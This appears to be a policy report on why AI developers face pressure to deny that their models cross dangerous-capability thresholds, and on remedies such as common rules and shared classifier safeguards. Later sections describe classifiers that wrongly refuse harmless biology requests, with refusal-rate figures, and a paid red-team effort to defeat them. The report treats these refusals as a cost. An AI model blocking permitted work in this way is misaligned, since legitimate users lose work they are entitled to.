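# Reducing the cost of honest dangerous-capability findings by AI developers

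## What a threshold finding is and why an honest one is costly

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or taking over the work of AI research. Most leading developers have stated in advance how much of such an ability would call for stronger protection. That level is called a capability threshold. A threshold finding is a developer's stated conclusion that a model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it.

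Developers mostly make these findings about their own products. A concession is a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, or that the developer can no longer rule this out. It commits the developer to safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and tighter protection against theft of the model. It may also delay a release while rivals carry on, and it creates a written record that the developer knew of a danger. A finding that the model is below the threshold has none of these consequences, so developers have an incentive to reach that finding. Proposals for weakening this incentive take five forms: binding all developers to the same requirements, sharing safeguards among them, protecting developers from liability for risks they disclose, having an outside body make the finding, and detaching the finding from automatic consequences.

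### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to upgrade its safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, because keeping the existing ones would meaningfully increase the risk. One threshold in that version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher one was the ability to substantially advance the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

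OpenAI uses two threshold levels. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. A model at "Critical" creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready during development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the twelve developers with published policies used capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve had stated conditions for halting a release, and eight had stated conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at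 least one that the model has not yet reached.

A limit on risk would be more principled than a limit on capability. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered the same approach for AI and concluded that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base such decisions on. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The developer sets these thresholds and may change them. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind.

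A threshold affects what a developer does only if someone attaches a consequence to it. Developers usually do this with an if-then commitment, which says that if a model has a stated ability, they will delay release or further development until stated safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it for a general audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his main example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model.

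Karnofsky presented this as a compromise between people who disagree about when the danger will arrive. Those who think it will come soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will come late or never have agreed to little more than some testing. But because the finding triggers the safeguards and the delay, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to avoid the finding. The rest of this report is about that side effect.

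### Inability arguments and the zone of ambiguity

While a model stays below a threshold, the developer can defend its release by arguing that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question (an inability argument). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simple version. The developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, divides this claim into capability red lines, and gives evidence for each that the system does not cross it.

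Clymer and colleagues work the argument out more fully in *Safety Cases* (2024). A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, first lists the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could bring about an unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, which it chooses so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the strategies. The developer trains the model further on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. Several things have to hold for the conclusion to follow:

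- The extra training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has.
- The model must remain incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of deployment.
- The red team must be roughly as good as real users, and as the AI system, at thinking up harmful strategies.

An inability argument that meets these conditions is strong because it would hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the weights.

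Dangerous capabilities are hard to test for. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that would directly show whether a model's advice helps people make weapons. Researchers would give capable people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. This experiment is too dangerous to run. Laboratory studies can approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but they are expensive and take months. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests in use, such as written questions on biology and chemistry, were far easier than the real task.

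Developers learn more when a model fails an easy test than when it passes. A model that does badly on biology questions would be unlikely to replace an expert adviser in a laboratory, so a failure supports the argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A pass shows only that this argument no longer works. Either result can also be misleading. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, and it may pass because it memorized similar problems from its training data. Some developers therefore introduce safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

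In its February announcement of the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the study was finished. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

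Most concessions state only that the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because the burden of proof is on showing safety. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. The company could therefore have to apply stronger safeguards without having shown that the model was dangerous. When Anthropic first applied them, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced a decision to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic likewise treats the model as having the abilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons. In such cases "we cannot rule it out" is accurate, but it makes a concession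 harder to defend inside a company, because the people who ask for the expense cannot point to a demonstrated danger.

Cybersecurity can produce a firmer finding, because a tester can run an exploit on an isolated machine and see whether it works, and there is no equivalent test for a pathogen. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working exploits for them.

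### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky gives the best first-hand description of how a burdensome threshold affects a developer's judgment. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and he led the development of the redesigned policy that the company released in February 2026. He published his description the same day, as a personal view.

Karnofsky's account concerns the thresholds above the one Anthropic had already treated as crossed. These higher thresholds covered substantial help to state weapons programs and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People at the company understood the old policy to require protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers once those thresholds were crossed. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the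 protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He also thought such a slowdown would be a mistake, because he did not believe rivals would follow.

Declaring one of these thresholds crossed could therefore have been, in Karnofsky's words, "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little public benefit to offset the damage. Anthropic had originally hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But a company that can say only that it is unsure has weak evidence for that purpose, and Karnofsky expected outsiders to regard a unilateral halt as a false alarm.

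In these circumstances Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that Anthropic's safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He said he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it were not in that position.

Karnofsky's account is useful evidence because he took part in the work and it does not flatter his employer. It has two weaknesses. He had been pressing for the redesign for about a year, partly because of the distortion of risk assessment. His assurance that no call was unreasonable is also the judgment of someone under the same pressure, and outsiders have little means of checking it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in March 2026, explains that costly mitigations, or even a pause, gave Anthropic a reason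 not to declare the higher thresholds reached, which could mislead others about the risk. But Williams and Freund were reporting the company's own justification for the change, so their paper is not independent evidence of the incentive. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that risk limits might tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk, and a limit on capabilities creates the same temptation.

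### The cost of conceding and the cost of denying

The pressure on developers takes several forms, which are lettered below because the five proposals act on different ones. Three of them apply to a developer that concedes a threshold finding.

**S, safeguards.** The developer has to build and run the safeguards, which also make the product worse for some customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on certain topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. S depends heavily on the threshold. Anthropic found the safeguards for its lower weapons threshold affordable, but it cited a report by the research organization RAND that judged the strongest grade of protection against theft of the model's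 weights impossible at present.

**D, delay and lost business.** A developer that waits for its safeguards loses customers to rivals that do not wait. Anthropic also makes a safety argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be right, but it also serves the company's business interest in not pausing.

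A written finding adds to the developer's **legal exposure (L)**. After an accident, a plaintiff could use it as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The finding can also create a duty. Under a statute like California's, a developer that has published a framework and then finds that a model has crossed one of its thresholds must follow the framework or break the law.

A developer that denies the capability faces different costs, most of them uncertain. Outside testers, an employee or an accident may reveal that the finding was false. Let q be the probability of exposure and P the resulting penalty, including fines, damages and lost trust. The developer also bears part of the harm that an under-protected model does. Call that part H. It is much smaller than the total harm, because most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the company.

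A developer that looks only at its own costs concedes when

S + D + L < qP + H

Suppose S = 40, D = 100, L = 30, q = 0.1, P = 500 and H = 20. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Conceding then costs 40 + 100 + 30 = 170 and denying costs 0.1 × 500 + 20 = 70, so the developer denies. The table changes one or two values at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Cost of conceding | Cost of denying | The developer |
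|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 70 | denies |
| Equal rules for all developers cut D to 20 | 90 | 70 | denies |
| Equal rules (D = 20) and shared safeguards (S = 15) | 65 | 70 | concedes |
| Legal exposure removed (L = 0) | 140 | 70 | denies |
| Exposure more likely (q = 0.4) | 170 | 220 | concedes |

Equal rules remove the largest cost, D, but the remaining 90 is still more than 70. If safeguards are also shared, the developer concedes by a narrow margin. Removing the legal exposure achieves little while D stays at 100, but combined with equal rules it would be enough, since S + D + L would then come to 60. A measure that has little effect alone can therefore change the developer's decision once another has removed most of the cost. Better detection is enough on its own in this example, because the developer concedes as soon as q rises above 0.3.

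The two remaining proposals do more than lower one term. If an outside body makes the finding, the developer no longer chooses between conceding and denying, although it may still influence what the body gets to see. Detaching the finding from automatic consequences lowers both S and D, because the developer can concede without having to apply the full set of safeguards or pause. Other numbers would rank the measures differently, so it matters which term is largest in practice. If legal exposure were the largest, protection from liability would come first.

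### Why doubt matters more than lying

The inequality assumes that a developer deciding whether to concede knows its model has crossed the threshold, but few developers do. In the zone of ambiguity they are unsure, which weakens the case for conceding. Suppose the developer assigns probability p to its model having crossed, and expects the penalty and the harm only if it has. Denying then costs p(qP + H), while the cost of conceding is unchanged. With the original numbers and p at one half, the cost of denying drops from 70 to 35. Even if equal rules and shared safeguards reduce the cost of conceding to 65, the developer would concede only if it were about 93 percent sure. A precautionary policy calls for conceding at a much lower probability.

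Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps to some extent. If a developer has promised to treat a model as dangerous unless it can show otherwise, then claiming to have ruled out a capability that its own tests left open is a false statement, which can be penalized whether or not the model is dangerous. But someone still has to decide what the tests left open. Staff choose which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, and how much weight to give its mistakes. A company under pressure can lean toward ruling out danger in each of these choices without anyone writing anything they believe is false.

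Recent findings show how much room there is for judgment. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help make known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the threshold for novel ones. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty", according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, about the next model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews such documents at length, called marginal assessments of this sort "a function of vibes". He thought they usually led to good decisions and agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it.

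Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's finding that its model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One test for that threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, METR's best estimate was just under a doubling and its upper estimate was well above it, so a careful, honest assessor could have reached either conclusion. A larger penalty for false statements would do little to change a decision like this one, because the people who made it may well have believed it was correct.

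## The case for binding all developers to the same requirements

In the worked example above, the largest cost of conceding was D, the business a developer loses while it waits for safeguards and its rivals carry on. Supporters of common requirements want to remove that cost by making every developer whose model reaches a given capability adopt the same safeguards. A developer that concedes would still pay for filters and security, but its competitors would face the same expense and delay, so customers could not avoid the wait by switching supplier.

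Two leading developers make this argument about their own position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold: those the company plans to take regardless of what others do, and those it recommends for the whole industry. The two sets are nearly the same for known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ most for models that could automate AI research, where the safeguards cost the most. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally. It instead promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and regular public reports.

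Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection. In an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of model weights a "collective-action problem", meaning each company gains little by acting alone even though all would benefit from acting together.

Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough, with countries harmonizing their standards of evidence. It does not propose a common list of controls. One practical reason it gives for a common judge is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

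Williams and Freund accepted that the collective action problem is real, but replied that a company which believes this should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had advocated for regulation less than its own reasoning required, though they acknowledged the difficult political environment. They also pointed out that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Their criticism concerns Anthropic's conduct and does not weaken the case for common rules. It does identify a practical weakness, because a company can cite the absence of common rules as a reason to do less, and it loses little if the rules never arrive.

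### What companies do when a rival is less careful

In the absence of common rules, several developers have written their rivals' behavior into their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if:

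- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework.

Google DeepMind considers a rival's release when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. According to its framework, its own release likely adds little risk "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models are secured to the same level. The passage does not require it to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards, or to stay ahead of that rival.

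Anthropic used to have a clause of the same kind. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this to any case in which another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 policy works in the other direction. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises to raise it in certain circumstances. For models that cross its automated-research threshold, it will delay development and release as needed in two cases:

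- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their protection.

The second promise depends on what Anthropic can find out about its rivals, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information. A single secretive competitor could prevent the promise from taking effect. Laws that only require developers to publish their practices would help by supplying some of the missing evidence.

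Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, contains no clause that relaxes safeguards when a rival does. Several of its cybersecurity thresholds compare the model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI, so a rival's release does not change the comparison. The main test in the 2025 version was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which would have been harder to meet once another company offered a similar model. Meta has replaced that test with whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

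A competitor clause makes it easier for a developer to admit that its model is dangerous, because the developer can still release it with lighter safeguards if a comparable model is already available with few. But Williams and Freund warn that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk even when it adds a good deal. OpenAI's third condition limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer sets that limit. Anthropic has tried to make it harder to argue quietly that its models add little to a high industry-wide risk. If it relies heavily on that argument, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report that makes it.

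### Coverage and duties under the state laws and the EU Code

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable models. California's applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with an act that the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as substantially modeled on the other two. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so few large developers could afford to withdraw from all three.

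The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Code of Practice gives providers of such models one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Who chooses the thresholds and safeguards | Annual independent audit |
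|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | The developer | No |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | The developer | No |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | As in California, with an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | The developer | Yes, from 2028 |
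| EU Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Adopt a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, report on each model, report incidents | The signatory, subject to the Code's general requirements | No |

These rules cover broadly the same companies and impose broadly the same paperwork, but they do not set a common capability threshold or minimum safeguard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on implementing California's law, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

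The Illinois audit does not change this. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor tests and reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework requirements. The auditor does not compare the developer's thresholds with those of its rivals. The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that it does not require them.

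Brookings credits the California law with "leveling the playing field", since much of it codifies what major companies already claimed to do. The law does stop a large developer from saving money by having no policy, or by abandoning one without consequence. But it does little to reduce D. If one developer's framework requires a three-month delay and its rival's does not, both can obey the law while the first loses customers to the second. A developer could even write a competitor clause into its framework, and lowering its safeguards under that clause would comply with the law.

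### Why a candid framework can cost more than a vague one

A law that holds each developer to its own framework puts the heaviest burden on the developer that promises most. The published frameworks differ considerably in how much an outsider could check. Meta, for example, provisionally rates a model as high risk if it solves at least 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. The model is then held back until Meta has run harder tests. In biology, one of Meta's example criteria for release is that the model refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on a named test.

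Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to decide later. The company may choose specific safeguards after a model reaches a threshold, and it must then judge whether they reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This may well describe the science fairly, and Meta also calls some of its numbers examples that it may revise.

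Suppose each company were legally required to follow its own framework, and both had a model of the same ability. An auditor could look up Meta's test score and see whether the company had released the model too early. At Google DeepMind, the auditor could mostly just check that the company had made an assessment and recorded its reasons. Meta would run a greater risk of a provable violation, and it might have to delay a release because of its own numerical limits when Google DeepMind could use its judgment. Meta's lawyers would then have good reason to recommend fewer numbers in the next version.

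Companies appear to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which includes practices beyond current legal requirements, remains a separate document. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents, and says it wants its main policy to concentrate on the most serious risks. An ordinary reason for this separation is that statutes define their terms differently from company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, uses "systemic" risk to cover the definitions in both laws. But keeping the documents separate may also keep the more demanding promises out of the text that a regulator enforces.

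California could reduce the advantage developers gain from writing vague frameworks. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state faces in implementing the law. If regulators required every developer to state its tests, the results that would count as crossing a threshold, and the safeguards that would follow, developers would no longer gain by being vague. They could still choose lenient thresholds, but outsiders could compare them.

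### Common safeguards depend on comparable findings

A law that set the same safeguards for every developer would still put honest developers at a disadvantage if each one decided for itself whether its model had crossed the threshold. A developer that admitted its model had crossed it would have to delay release, while a rival with an equally dangerous model could deny the capability, release at once, and take business from the honest developer.

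Suppose, using the invented numbers from the earlier example, that two developers have models over the threshold and share safeguards (S = 15), and that legal exposure is unchanged (L = 30). D is 20 if the rival also concedes and 100 if it does not.

| | Cost of conceding | Cost of denying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival concedes | 65 | 70 | concede |
| The rival denies | 145 | 70 | deny |

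Each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both may concede or both may deny, and the law alone does not determine which. If the developers did not share safeguards, S would be 40, and each would do better by denying whether the other conceded or denied. The table leaves out the customers a developer gains by denying while its rival concedes, which would make denial more tempting.

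Supporters of common requirements need a way to make findings comparable. The simplest is to specify the tests and the results that trigger the safeguards. This works better for hacking than for biology, where many results are ambiguous. Specified tests would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that its predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and in 2024 replaced them with a general duty to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Such a duty adapts better, but two developers can apply it to similar models and reach different answers.

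### Developers outside the rules

The most common objection to binding all developers is that no legislature can reach all of them. A state or national law may apply to a foreign company that offers a model in its market, but a regulator can do little to enforce it against a company with no staff or assets there. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can train away the model's refusals or run it without any filter.

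An American company can build its products on a foreign open-weight model instead of paying a domestic developer for access. A developer that delays a release under American rules could therefore lose some customers to models that those rules do not cover.

Partial coverage still removes the cost of losing customers to rivals that are also covered. How much this helps depends on where the lost customers would go. In the example, D, the cost of lost business, is 100 when no rival has to wait. If a fifth of that business would go to developers outside the rules, common requirements reduce D to 20, and a developer with shared safeguards concedes. If half would go outside, D is 50, conceding costs 15 + 50 + 30 = 95, and the developer denies. It would concede only if another measure also removed its legal exposure, reducing the cost to 65. With shared safeguards alone, the developer concedes only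 if less than a quarter of the business would go outside the rules.

That share probably varies by product and over time. A company that needs the most capable model has few alternatives to the large American developers, as long as open-weight models trail the leaders by some months. A company that wants cheap, adequate performance can switch more easily. An uncovered competitor would also probably catch up during a year's delay, but might not during a delay of a few weeks. The reply is therefore strongest for short delays to the most capable models.

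Incomplete coverage can also make safeguards more expensive. Under Anthropic's recommendations for automated research, a developer should protect its weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. An agreement that included the major powers could therefore make security cheaper, whereas if the rules bound only American companies, those companies would still have to defend against foreign states.

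Governments can also restrict which models buyers use. For example, a government could forbid its contractors to use models from developers not bound by the rules. Covered developers would then stand to lose less business to those models. But a malicious user could still download the weights, so much of the danger would remain.

### Federal law and the companies' positions in 2026

A federal statute could apply one set of requirements across the United States, but it could also override state laws and replace them with something weaker. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules, which is the usual argument for a single national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it fears overregulation. The same analysis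 describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, but a federal law based on that consensus would still lack common thresholds.

Two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would rely mainly on audits by federally licensed private bodies. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still treated California's law as the working model, while the federal government was undecided on similar questions. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027.

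The companies' positions stop short of an agreement to slow down together. Anthropic asks for governance of all relevant developers and promises delays on the conditions described above. Google DeepMind has asked for common industry standards on security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, announced that the company, acting alone, had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

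OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When it confirmed the Critical finding in September, it also restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI accepted these burdens though no rule required its rivals to do the same, so D does not always prevent a concession. But the security incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason to slow down, and a developer without such an incident might have decided differently.

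## The case for sharing safeguards among developers

Common requirements would reduce the business a developer loses by waiting, but each developer would still have to pay for its own safeguards, the term S in the inequality above. Supporters of sharing want to reduce that cost too. A developer that can install safeguards another company has already built and tested can concede a dangerous capability without first starting an expensive engineering project. It would also lose less business to rivals because it would not have to delay its model while building its own safeguards.

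Anthropic's experience supports the case for sharing safeguards. The company found the safeguards for its lower weapons threshold affordable, and it says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers, AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It published its classifier method four months before it first applied those safeguards to a model.

The cost of safeguards comes from building them, running them on every request, turning away some legitimate users, and fitting them into the developer's own products and those of its partners. Sharing reduces some of these costs much more than others.

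### Building and running a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system. The team wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated conversations of both kinds, which the team translated and paraphrased to make them more varied. The team then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers as it produced them. To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The team estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

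Another developer could avoid repeating much of this work by reusing the constitution and the conversations, which can train several kinds of classifier. A small developer would save the most relative to its size, because writing and testing a constitution costs about the same regardless of how many customers a developer has.

Running the classifiers was a larger ongoing expense. An improved version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer requests. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic noted that this was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

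A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a design that uses much less compute. They first replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single one that reads both together. This gave better protection but used 50 percent more compute. They then reduced the compute by checking conversations in two stages, and finally by using a probe for the first stage. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined the scores from both to decide whether to block the answer.

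| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of customer traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* needed about one twenty-ninth as much computing as the earlier one. The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, is measured against the single classifier, which used more computing. The final design still adds roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. This percentage depends on the model, since the same classifier adds proportionally less to a model that takes more computing to run.

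Wrongful refusals probably fell by less than the 87 percent (from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent) that Anthropic reports in its summary. The 0.38 figure was the increase in the refusal rate over an unguarded model, estimated from a small sample, while the 0.05 figure was the share of all requests that the new system would have blocked during a month of customer traffic. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the older design, which makes the drop closer to a third. Either way, very few customers would have noticed the new system.

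The probe takes the least compute to run of any part of this system, but it is the hardest part to share. It reads the internal numbers of one model, so a developer with a different model has to train its own. Developers can still copy the method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which a language model gives a second opinion on some of the cases a probe has screened. It cites earlier work by Cunningham and others, and notes that checking in stages is a much older idea.

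### Turning away legitimate users

These low refusal rates come from classifiers that block a narrow range of questions about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer sure that such a narrow filter was enough. Anthropic was concerned that well-resourced attackers could use the model for dangerous biological research, and models had become better at practical scientific work. It therefore sent questions on most topics in biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

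Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months, so the company released the model with almost all biology blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, and by August had cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. If another developer had made a precise classifier available in June, Anthropic could have avoided many of the wrongful refusals without delaying the release. Sharing can therefore reduce delays as well as the cost of the safeguards themselves.

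Some later improvements came from allowing users to do more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's programming tool, partly because Anthropic had decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities. Another developer could not get that part of the reduction from a better classifier alone, because it would have to make the same judgment about acceptable risk.

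In August, professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for drug development because it sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organizations could apply in November for a less restricted version. Someone has to vet those applicants, even if the classifier improves.

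Outside measurements suggest that safeguards of similar strictness can differ widely in how often they refuse legitimate users. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of whether three Claude models would screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxin sequences and 37.6 percent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences, 76.4 percent, but only 6.6 percent of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind. Results from such a specialized task are weak evidence about refusals in everyday use, but a developer whose model behaves like Sonnet 5 could avoid refusing many legitimate users by adopting whatever made Opus 4.8 more selective.

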